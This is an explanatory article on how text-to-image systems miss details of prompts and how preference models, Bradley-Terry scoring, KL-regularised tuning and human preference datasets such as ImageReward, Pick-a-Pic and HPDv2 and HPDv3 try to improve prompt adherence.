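# Preference modelling for prompt following in text-to-image systems

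## How text-to-image systems read a prompt, and how they miss it

Preference modelling is a way to get text-to-image systems to produce the picture the user asked for. A text-to-image system, such as DALL·E, Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Midjourney, generates an image from a written description called the prompt. Researchers show people pairs of generated images, record which one each person chooses, train a model to predict those choices, and tune the generator towards images that the model scores highly. These systems are widely used, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week for OpenAI's products alone.

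Images from text-to-image systems are often photorealistic, but they often leave out or alter something in the prompt. Prompt adherence (also called "faithfulness" or "text-image alignment") is how completely an image shows what the prompt states. Poor adherence comes from how these systems turn words into pictures and from what their training rewards. The prompt "three red cubes to the left of a blue ball on a wooden table" illustrates most of these causes.

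### From prompt to picture

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) divides the usual design into three parts. A text encoder, a language model trained separately beforehand, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Guided by these embeddings, a generator produces a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A decoder then expands the latent into pixels.

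The generator is usually a diffusion model or its close relative, a flow model. Both turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. To train a flow model, engineers take the latent x₀ of a real picture and blend it with noise ε:

x_σ = (1 − σ) x₀ + σ ε

Here σ runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, the value of σ and the embeddings of the picture's caption, and predicts ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise at σ = 1, predicts the direction, moves a short way against it, and repeats until σ reaches 0. The network receives the prompt's embeddings at every step. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, but the loop is much the same.

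Some newer systems have no separate text encoder. Instead, a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images, reads the prompt and then predicts the image as a series of tokens, much as a chatbot predicts its next word. Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, encode a 256-by-256-pixel image as 1,024 tokens, each drawn from 64,000 visual codes. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it works token by token, and contrasted it with the diffusion-based DALL·E. Less is public about more recent models, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) does not describe the model's architecture.

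Both designs commonly use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the prompt's effect on the picture. During training, engineers delete the caption from a share of the examples (a tenth, in most of Chandrasegaran and colleagues' runs), so that the network also learns to make pictures without a prompt. At generation time, the system computes one prediction with the prompt, c, and one without it, u, and combines them as u + γ(c − u). When γ is above 1, this exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The formula applies to the prompt as a whole and does not check for individual details, such as whether the third cube has appeared.

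### What the training rewards

A network that lowers the training loss has learned which pictures are likely to accompany which captions. Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026) observe in *ORCA* that this objective "does not directly reward" tying the structure of a sentence to the composition of a picture. The loss is a squared error over the whole latent, with no separate term for the number of cubes or which side of the ball they are on. Judged without its caption, a picture of a table with two red cubes is also about as likely as one with three.

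Training captions make the problem worse. Large training sets consist mostly of images and text from the web. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied OpenAI's DALL·E 3, lists what such text tends to omit: objects in the background, the number and position of things, their colours and sizes, and any lettering in the picture. One example is a photograph of a bathtub captioned "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". If pictures of three cubes mostly have captions like "toy blocks", a generator has few chances to learn how the word "three" should affect an image.

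### Where the sentence gets lost

The text encoder also limits how much of a prompt a system can use. Early systems such as Stable Diffusion relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. Generators that use the original encoder have the same limit, as *Long-CLIP* (2024) notes, so details beyond it don't affect the image. The human-written descriptions in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023), which were meant to cover everything in an image, averaged 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens, more than sixteen times the limit.

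The limit persisted after the first generation of systems. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP cut off the ends of many long prompts in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, although the lost text mostly concerned style. These models also use a T5 encoder, so truncation should do the most harm in systems that have only CLIP. Generators can still get the cube prompt wrong, even though its fourteen words fit easily within the limit.

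Text-to-image systems misread prompts partly because CLIP behaves rather like a bag of words. According to Hemmat and colleagues, its text encoder captures which concepts a caption contains but loses how they relate, because training it to match images with captions did not require it to preserve syntax. Given "a red cube and a blue ball", it may keep both colours and both shapes but lose which colour goes with which shape. Developers added T5, a model trained only on language, to preserve that structure, but the errors persisted. Hemmat and colleagues conclude that the information now reaches the generator in a form that its training never connected to visual composition.

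In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced the embedding of each word in a prompt with the average of that word's embeddings at the same position in unrelated sentences. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but carries no information about the rest of the prompt. An automatic judge rated the images that Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein produced from these substitutes about as good as their ordinary ones, even for prompts with counts, positions and several coloured objects. This also suggests that the generator itself does most of the parsing. It doesn't show that the generator parses well, because the baseline was the same generator's usual output, including its mistakes.

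### The kinds of error

The table shows what typically goes wrong. Its last row needs a different prompt, because the cubes carry no writing.

| Error | Prompt | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | three red cubes to the left of a blue ball on a wooden table | Three red cubes on the table and no ball |
| Swapped attribute | the same | Three blue cubes and a red ball |
| Wrong count | the same | Two red cubes, or four |
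| Wrong position | the same | The cubes to the right of the ball |
| Wrong lettering | a shop sign reading "OPEN LATE" | A sign reading "OPEN LAATE" |

*CoBind* (2026) adds leakage, a variant of the swapped attribute in which one attribute spreads over several objects, as when only the cubes should be red but the ball is red too. All of these errors can occur in a crisp, convincing image.

Current generators are good at including the objects a user names and fairly good at giving them their attributes, though *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) still lists missing objects and wrong attributes among the faults of strong generators. Counting and spatial relations remain hard, as Kamath and colleagues found with human annotators, and *DynEval* (2026) reports that counting gets rapidly worse as a prompt adds objects and attributes. DALL·E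 3 also dropped or added characters in lettering. Betker and colleagues suspected that this happened because T5's tokens stand for whole words, which left the model to work out the spelling itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) later advertised reliable lettering.

Small error rates compound quickly when a prompt has many parts. Kamath and colleagues break a prompt into single objects, attributes, counts and relations. By their method, the cube prompt has nine parts: three, red, cubes, left of, blue, ball, on, wooden, table. A generator that got each part right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all nine right in only 39 per cent of its images.

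### Adherence, aesthetics and intent

Aesthetics is how attractive and well made an image is, and adherence is how closely it matches the prompt. If a prompt asks for three red cubes and a blue ball in a given arrangement, a beautifully lit image with only two cubes has good aesthetics but poor adherence. A clumsy drawing with three cubes in the right place has poor aesthetics but good adherence. Either might disappoint the person who typed the prompt. User intent covers everything that person wants from the image, including what the prompt leaves out. For example, a teacher preparing a counting exercise may need a plain background and clear gaps between the cubes but mention neither, so an image can match every word of her prompt and still be useless to her.

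The line between stated and unstated is blurry. One of Abdulrahman and colleagues' test prompts is "a cherry tree in winter", for which an ordinary generator drew spring blossoms. The prompt doesn't mention bare branches, but any reader would infer them, unlike the teacher's plain background, which nobody could infer from her prompt.

People who judge images easily confuse adherence to the prompt with other qualities, so careful studies help them separate the two. Kamath and colleagues only needed to know whether the image matched the prompt, but they also asked annotators whether the image was of good quality, to help them keep the two judgements apart. Betker and colleagues asked separately which image better fitted the caption, which one the rater would rather see, and which contained more coherent objects, and they hid the caption for the last two questions. The answer to "which do you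 prefer?" alone mixes adherence, aesthetics and the rater's guess at intent in unknown proportions.

### Ways to improve adherence

Developers raise adherence in four main ways: better training captions, stronger text encoders, rewriting the prompt before generation, and preference tuning. A commercial release may combine several of these with a larger model and new data, so a jump in adherence from one product to the next is weak evidence for the effect of any one change. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL·E 3's lead over its competitors does not measure the effect of its captions alone. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar bildgenerering med 4o* (2025), the Swedish version of the GPT-4o image launch page, credits joint training on images and text and aggressive post-training, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

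Betker and colleagues tested the effect of training captions in a controlled experiment. They trained a captioning model to write long descriptions of images, covering surroundings, colours and visible text as well as the main subject. They then trained otherwise identical generators on the original captions, on short synthetic ones and on long synthetic ones. The generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher when tested against original captions and much higher against long ones. The experiment used the CLIP score, which measures the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of image and caption. Because CLIP is weak with syntax, this score is poor at detecting a swapped colour. Generators trained on synthetic captions can also pick up the captioner's faults. The captioner in this experiment was unreliable about where objects stood, and the researchers blame this for DALL·E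 3's trouble with phrases such as "to the left of".

The case for stronger text encoders is less settled. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses the language half of a vision-language model, which reads text and images together, partly to handle long prompts, counting, spatial relations and lettering. *Lens* (2026) compared four versions of a small generator that differed only in their encoder, and reports that strong encoders improve prompt following and speed up training. This seems at odds with Spingarn and colleagues' finding that trained generators make little use of anything beyond word meanings and word order. A rich encoder may help a generator more during training than when it produces images afterwards. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found no benefit from pretraining on text alone, but their main measure compares generated images as a group with real ones, so it doesn't directly test prompt following.

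A language model can expand the user's prompt into a detailed description for the generator, without any change to the generator itself. Betker and colleagues used GPT-4 for this with DALL·E 3, partly because a generator trained on long captions does best with long prompts, and the practice is now common in production systems. Rewriting helps most when the image depends on something the prompt only implies, but it adds a model call for each picture. Abdulrahman and colleagues avoid that call by training the text encoder to imitate the rewriter. Rewriting also fills in details the user left open, which may improve the picture but may not match what the user meant. In the instructions Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4, an example turns "a man holding a sword" into a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest.

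Preference tuning starts with a working image generator. Developers collect preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. They usually train a preference model on these pairs to score images, commonly using the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of one image being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. They then adjust the generator to make high-scoring images more likely. Alternatively, they skip the preference model and adjust the generator directly on the pairs.

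## How a preference model turns choices into a score

People who compare two images record only which one they chose, but a preference model has to give each image a score. The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to scores. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

### From choices to scores

Let A and B be two images for the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry model assumes that

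P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each image a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent, a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses an equivalent form in which each image has a strength of e^r, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

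The training loss follows from asking which scores make the recorded choices most probable. If a person chose image w over image l, the model gave that choice a probability of σ(r(w) − r(l)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the pairs gives the probability of the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

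loss = − average of log σ(r(w) − r(l))

This is logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the chosen image scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Each training step raises the chosen image's score relative to the other's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so choices the model already predicts well change it little.

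The same loss can handle rankings and ties. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt. A ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 pairs. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained their scorer, PickScore, by counting a tie as half a win for each image, so the loss for a tied pair is lowest when the scores are equal.

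### Why scores compare only within a prompt

Suppose two images for the cube prompt score 2 and 1. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices, because the extra 100 cancels in the subtraction. In general, adding any amount b(c) that depends only on the prompt c leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, so the preference pairs can't determine b(c).

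Scores for different prompts therefore can't be compared directly. If a portrait scores 3 and a picture of cubes scores 2, the portrait isn't necessarily the better answer to its prompt. No fixed score marks an image as acceptable either, because an image can have the highest score for its prompt just because the alternatives are worse. Scores for the same prompt can still be compared. In best-of-N selection, for example, a system generates N images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The term b(c) is the same for all N images, so it doesn't affect the choice.

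The Bradley-Terry model also scores all the images for a prompt on a single scale. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Real choices may not fit this pattern if people compare A with B mainly on missing objects and B with C mainly on style.

### One score for two qualities

The main weakness for prompt adherence appears when the two images have different strengths. Suppose image A shows everything in the cube prompt, but the picture is flat and plain. Image B is beautifully lit but has no blue ball. Let adherence add 0.8 to A's score relative to B's, and let aesthetics subtract 1.2:

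r(A) − r(B) = 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4

P(A preferred to B) = σ(−0.4) = 0.40

Sixty people in a hundred choose B, the image without the ball, and the loss is lowest when B's score is 0.4 higher than the other image's. The model therefore learns to rank B higher. This correctly predicts people's choices but is a misleading measure of how well the images follow the prompt.

The values 0.8 and 1.2 do not appear in the data. Contributions of 0 and −0.4, or of 2 and −2.4, would predict the same choices between these two images. Other pairs can help separate adherence from aesthetics, but only if the two vary independently across those pairs. If the more attractive image usually also follows the prompt better, a model can predict most choices from attractiveness alone.

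Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, make this argument precise by splitting the score of an image x for a prompt c into two parts:

r(x, c) = g(x) + m(x, c)

An image's score for a prompt can be written as g(x) + m(x, c), where g(x) is the image's average score over many prompts and m(x, c) depends on how well the image matches this particular prompt. With two images for one prompt, the loss depends on the difference in g plus the difference in m, so a change in either can reduce it. Su and colleagues therefore add pairs with one image and two descriptions, one true and one false. Because g(x) is the same for both descriptions, it cancels, and the model has to learn from the match. These pairs also compare scores across prompts, which ordinary pairs never do. A model could still learn which descriptions sound plausible without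 using the image, so the false descriptions need to read as naturally as the true ones.

Some existing scorers appear to have a large image-only part. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between the margins that ImageReward and an aesthetic score gave the winning image over the losing one. This doesn't prove that ImageReward rewards looks instead of adherence to the prompt, because a better generator may improve both. More direct evidence comes from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), which found that preference models favour attractive faces regardless of the caption. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its annotation instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste.

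### What separate scores preserve

Using a separate score for each quality preserves both of the example's original numbers. People would choose A 69 per cent of the time if asked only which image fits the prompt better, since σ(0.8) = 0.69, and 23 per cent of the time if asked only which looks better. A developer who cares more about adherence could double its weight, which gives 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 and puts A ahead. None of this is possible if the data contain only the overall choice. Scoring the two qualities separately does require people to judge them separately, which they find difficult.

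*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores an image using a vision-language model's answers to 61 yes/no questions, which cover the image's match to the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity and safety. The score is a weighted sum of the "yes" answers, with weights fitted by logistic regression on the difference between two images' answers. This is still a Bradley-Terry model, but anyone can read how much each answer counts. When selecting pairs for tuning a generator, the researchers keep only those in which the winner does at least as well as the loser on every dimension, which leaves fewer training pairs. They would discard the pair of A and B, so the generator would never learn from it that good lighting can make up for a missing ball.

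*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also fits weights to explicit criteria, but a vision-language model proposes the criteria after examining human choices. The default set-up needs only 256 preference pairs.

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number, so developers have to combine the scores again. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a Bradley-Terry scorer on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare images from competing systems. They write that it "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence", and they add a separate adherence score. Before summing the scores, they subtract each one's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that a score with a wider range doesn't dominate. Developers still have to trade adherence off against aesthetics,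 but they can now inspect and change the balance between them.

### What different scorers can perceive

A preference model can reward an image for including the third cube only if the model can detect that cube. Detection depends partly on how the model combines the image with the prompt.

PickScore and HPSv2, the scorer that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, introduced, both start from CLIP and keep its separate encoders. As with the CLIP score, the result depends on the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the image's:

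r(x, c) = T × (text embedding of c · image embedding of x)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and T is a learned scaling factor. This is quick to compute, but the image encoder summarises the picture without access to the prompt. HPSv2 shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, then reduces it to 1,024 numbers. Lettering 20 pixels high in a 1,024-pixel image becomes about 4 pixels high, too small to check the spelling. HPSv2 also has CLIP's 77-token limit, and both scorers start with CLIP's weakness in syntax.

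ImageReward uses BLIP, a network that processes the words and the image together. Cross-attention lets the features of each word draw on features from different parts of the image, and a small network then turns the result into a score. In principle, this lets the scorer check whether the red region is also the cube when the prompt asks for a red cube. But when Su and colleagues gave ImageReward one image with a true and a false description, it was very good at detecting that a described object was missing and close to chance on spatial relations. Xu and colleagues collected separate ratings for prompt match and image quality, but they trained ImageReward only on the overall ranking.

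HPSv3 (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vision-language model that can already answer questions about pictures. A small network, called a scoring head, turns the model's internal features into an average score and a spread. HPSv3 calculates an image's chance of being preferred over the whole range of likely scores, which allows for inconsistent annotators. It handles spatial relations far better than ImageReward, but Su and colleagues found that a similar vision-language model with no preference training did better still. They conclude that training on preferences erodes visual reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because they compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL, whereas Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL as its starting point. However, Su and colleagues saw the same loss when they trained a scorer from another Qwen model.

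Another option is to keep the vision-language model's ability to answer in words. VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to "Does this figure show '{text}'?", where {text} is the prompt. Because the question is only about whether the image matches the prompt, VQAScore measures adherence more directly than a score fitted to overall choices. However, it gives one score for the whole prompt and doesn't show which part of the image is wrong. *RewardDance* (2025) also uses the probability of "yes" as its reward, and its largest version has 26 billion parameters. Its model can also take instructions and reference examples as input, and reason before answering.

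Su and colleagues trained the "yes" probability directly on human choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. This kept most of the model's visual reasoning but predicted preferences slightly less well than a scoring head. Part of the reason may be that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so two images' scores can differ by at most 1. The predicted chance that a person will choose the better image therefore can't exceed 73 per cent, even when that image is obviously better.

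*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator as the scorer. It converts the image to a latent, adds a little noise and passes it with the prompt through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It then averages the image features over all positions at four depths of the model, and a small network turns these averages into a score. As a training signal, DiT-Reward led to more realistic images than HPSv3 but slightly weaker prompt adherence. Yang and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model captures more about visual structure and a vision-language model more about following text. They propose adding the generator's text features, which DiT-Reward leaves out.

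### The score as a training goal

To tune a generator, developers usually look for the version that maximises

expected score − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ original generator)

The expected score is the average score of the images that the tuned generator produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned generator's distribution of images has moved from the original generator's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the tuned generator produces more images that the original would rarely have produced. The constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

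For a given prompt, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each image by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original generator made images A and B equally often and no others, A would make up 40 per cent of the new output with β = 1, the same as its share of human choices, but less than 2 per cent with β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a modest human preference for the prettier image can therefore produce a generator that almost never draws the ball.

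Without a penalty, the best solution is to produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, and variety disappears. The penalty also guards against errors in the preference model, which learned from a limited range of images and may give high scores to strange images unlike any that people judged. However, the penalty limits only how far the generator moves. If the score favours B, the generator still moves towards B, but more slowly or less far. A penalty also does not always prevent over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Yang and colleagues saw this happen with β set at 0.01.

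Direct preference optimisation, which tunes a generator on preference pairs without a separate preference model, relies on the same solution. Solving it for the score gives

r(x, c) = β × log(tuned probability of x / original probability of x) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other, so developers can use the two generators' probabilities directly in the loss. They no longer need a separate scorer, but the training signal still mixes different qualities because each pair records only an overall choice.

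### What one score loses when people disagree

The 60–40 split between B and A could mean that everyone finds the choice close and picks B three times in five, or that 60 per cent of people always want B and 40 per cent always want A. The pooled choices look the same in both cases, so the model gives B the same lead of 0.4. If people do have fixed tastes, a generator tuned with a weak penalty will nearly always give the 40 per cent the image they didn't want.

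*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) examines pairs of images on which two users made opposite choices. A scorer that receives only the prompt and the image must rank each pair the same way for both users, so it predicts only one of their choices correctly, and its accuracy on such pairs is 50 per cent. More data of the same kind can't change this. The paper's own scorer, PAMELA, also receives a profile of the user, so it can give the same image different scores for different people. If the system knows something about each user, this could help both the teacher who wants a plain background for her counting exercise and an illustrator who types the same prompt but wants a rich background.

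Disagreement can also come from error, such as a careless click. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research on language data which found that disagreement can reflect ambiguity, different interpretations or different values, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. For images, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they usually can't tell noise from a real difference in taste. Their dataset doesn't record which annotator made each choice, so nobody can use it to find groups with consistent tastes.

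Several scorers treat disagreement as uncertainty. HPSv3 does this by giving each score a spread, and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does it by replacing Bradley-Terry with a Thurstone model. The Thurstone model adds random, bell-curve noise to each image's score to represent ambiguous human judgement. More noise moves the predicted probability towards 50 per cent, so the model is less confident about contested pairs. But each image still has only one central score, and these scorers don't record who prefers which image.

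People may also agree more about one quality than another. For image editing, *EditReward* (2025) had annotators rate instruction following and visual quality separately. It found that the amount of disagreement differed between the two, and trained a scorer with a separate output for each. If everyone agrees that image B has no ball but people disagree about its lighting, a separate adherence score can reflect the agreement about the ball.

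## What people were asked to choose, and what they chose

A preference model learns the criteria behind people's choices, which depend partly on the question researchers asked. Some datasets record only whether an image matches its prompt. Most of the large ones record which image people prefer overall, and for several of these, researchers told people to rank a good-looking image above one that follows the prompt better.

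### The early datasets

For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues wrote 2,700 simple prompts that combined an object with a count, a colour, a background or all three, such as "two green dogs in a city", and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 27,528 images. Labellers saw three images for a prompt and judged only whether each one matched it, marking the image "good" or "bad", or skipping it if they couldn't tell. They marked 70 per cent of the images as good when the prompt specified a colour, but only 34 per cent when it specified a count.

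Yes/no labels measure adherence directly. Lee and colleagues chose them because people would rarely disagree about whether an image matched one of their prompts, and expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) used a similar question. Its annotators judged the match between image and prompt, and considered image quality only if it was poor enough to affect that match.

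For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took 8,878 prompts and their images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. Annotators hired through a professional company rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (whether it looked realistic, attractive and free of errors) and its overall quality. They then ranked the images for each prompt, which produced 136,892 comparisons.

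The annotators often had to choose between an image that matched the prompt better and one that looked better. Their instructions said that for most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness mattered more than matching the prompt, except when an image clearly matched better and was only slightly worse in other ways. In one example, an image of a slightly unnatural cat dressed as Napoleon ranks above an image that fits the prompt less well.

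Kirstain and colleagues collected the Pick-a-Pic dataset through a web app. Users typed their own prompts, saw two images and either chose one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The version of the dataset that Kirstain and colleagues used to train PickScore has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. A later version, described in *FestDPO* (2026), has 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts.

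Pick-a-Pic's users knew what they wanted, so their choices can reflect wishes they left out of the prompt. But the dataset doesn't record their reasons. Someone who typed the cube prompt and kept a picture with two cubes may have liked the lighting, missed the error or decided that two cubes were enough.

Wu and colleagues returned to paid annotators for HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. Fifty labellers and seven checkers produced 798,090 choices. The images came from nine generators and a set of real photographs. Some prompts were photograph captions and others came from DiffusionDB. ChatGPT first rewrote the DiffusionDB prompts, because many contained stock style words or contradictory requests that made it hard to judge how well an image matched its prompt. About 15 per cent of the original DiffusionDB prompts named the artist Greg Rutkowski.

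HPDv2's instructions favour looks even more clearly than ImageReward's. Annotators were told to put the image with more aesthetic appeal and fidelity first, even if the other one matched the prompt better, and to rely more on the prompt when the images were about equally appealing. For "a cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture of a cat with elf ears should beat a blurry, malformed one. By the same rule, the well-lit picture without the ball should beat the plain one that follows the cube prompt, so a scorer that ranks them this way has learned what the annotators were told to do.

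### Separate ratings and marked errors

In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected a separate judgement of prompt adherence for every pair of images. Their MHP dataset has 918,315 pairs, drawn from 607,541 images by nine generators. For each pair, three crowd workers rated both images from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail, prompt adherence and overall quality. The adherence rating covered the number of objects, their attributes and positions, and anything missing or superfluous. Zhang and colleagues then kept only which image scored higher, so a pair rated 5 and 4 counts the same as a pair rated 5 and 1.

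In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called RichHF-18K from about 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images, most of them photorealistic. They asked annotators to identify errors by placing points on parts of the image that looked implausible or contradicted the prompt, and by clicking on each word of the prompt that the image had missed or misrepresented. Annotators also gave each image four scores, each out of five. Three people annotated each image, and a majority vote decided which words to mark.

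An image with two red cubes and no ball shows how much more a model can learn from these formats:

| What people record | Example | What a model can learn about adherence |
|---|---|---|
| One overall choice | The other image wins | Something about this image was worse, possibly only its lighting |
| A separate rating for the match | The other image matches better | This image follows the prompt less well, for an unknown reason |
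| Marked words | "three" and "ball" | The count is wrong and the ball is missing |

A model trained on overall choices learns about the ball only if balls affect enough of them. A separate rating for prompt following removes most of the influence of lighting, but the model still needs many examples to work out which errors lower the rating. Marked words identify the error directly, even when an object is missing and there is nowhere in the image to place a point. But marking takes more work, and RichHF-18K is far smaller than the datasets of pairs.

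### The current datasets

Ma and colleagues built HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, partly to replace images from outdated generators. It has 1.08 million images, each paired with its prompt, and 1.17 million comparisons. The images include 57,759 high-quality photographs, 331,955 images made by Midjourney users, and the output of newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. For the Midjourney images, the dataset uses choices that users had already made among four images. For the rest, 9 to 19 annotators judged each comparison, after passing a test based on the choices of 20 professional artists.

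HPDv3 is much larger and newer than HPDv2, but its annotators still chose the image they preferred overall. In their guideline, Ma and colleagues list detail, artistry and aesthetics among the things to consider, and tell annotators "do not only consider the text and image correlation". The interface shows the prompt, and adherence to it is one of the criteria, but nobody recorded how much adherence contributed to each choice.

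*HPSv3++* (2026) introduces HPDv3++, a dataset that separates text following from aesthetics. Its creators collected 185,000 prompts and used Qwen-Image, a more recent generator, to make six images for each. Annotators compared pairs of these images twice, once for aesthetics and once for how well they followed the text, including its objects, attributes, spatial relations and lettering. The final dataset has about 212,000 pairs, 95,000 for text following and 117,000 for aesthetics. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, so the comparisons resemble those in reinforcement learning, which ranks several images from one generator.

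Filtering HPDv3++ may have removed some useful judgements. Two models, HPSv3 and a general vision-language model, checked every human choice, and the researchers discarded a choice if both models disagreed with it. This cut the text-following pairs by about a third, from 145,000 to 95,000. Some of the discarded choices were surely mistakes, but if both models miscounted the cubes in an image, the filter would discard a correct human judgement. Losing such judgements matters because models learn least from data that contains only what existing models already get right. HPSv3 is also an odd choice for checking text following, since it was trained on overall preferences.

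Public image arenas, like the one that supplied the votes for Ban and colleagues' scorer, are another large source of choices. They turn visitors' votes into Elo ratings, a method from chess that ranks systems by wins and losses. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes LM Arena as the largest, with millions of votes on more than 50 models. Arena votes keep up with new generators better than a fixed dataset can, but a single vote doesn't separate adherence to the prompt from looks.

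Some arenas give voters more guidance. Alibaba AI Arena uses more than 200 evaluators from different professions and lists subject accuracy as a separate dimension. K-Sort Arena asks people to rank several images at once. According to *K-Sort Eval* (2026), it has gathered over 1,800 votes on 35 text-to-image models, which yield more than 10,800 pairwise comparisons. Voters judged inconsistently despite training and guidelines.

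In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) used Rapidata, a service that collects quick judgements from people around the world, to gather more than 2 million votes on 4,512 images from four generators, or over 400 votes per image. Separate questions covered style preference, coherence and match to the prompt. In the Rapidata preference votes examined in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026), voters never saw the prompt, so their votes measure only which image people like to look at, not how well it matches the prompt.

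### How far people agree

Two people choosing at random between two images would agree half the time. The published agreement rates are higher, but they measure different things.

| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | One annotator's choices with another's | 65.3% |
| Pick-a-Pic | Outsiders' choices with the original user's | 68.0% |
| HPDv2 | Annotators' choices, for each pair of generators | 61.6% to 93.1% |
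| HPDv3 | Choices of the annotators who judged each pair | 76.5% |
| RichHF-18K | Three annotators' scores, all within one point on a five-point scale | About 85% |

ImageReward's 65.3 per cent agreement rate between annotators limits how well any scorer can predict a single annotator's choices. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular image with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.653 when p is about 0.78. A scorer that always picked the more popular image would therefore match a single annotator only about 78 per cent of the time. If annotators are more divided on some pairs than on others, the limit is lower.

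The outsiders in the Pick-a-Pic test were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Random answers would have scored 56.8 per cent, because the test gave half a point when either the user or the outsider, but not both, declared a tie. Kirstain and colleagues say the outsiders' result was modest because they did not know what the user had in mind, although ordinary differences in taste would also lower the score.

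In HPDv2, agreement between annotators varied widely with the images being compared. Annotators agreed 93.1 per cent of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2 per cent of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4. A high agreement rate may therefore reflect easy choices rather than careful annotators.

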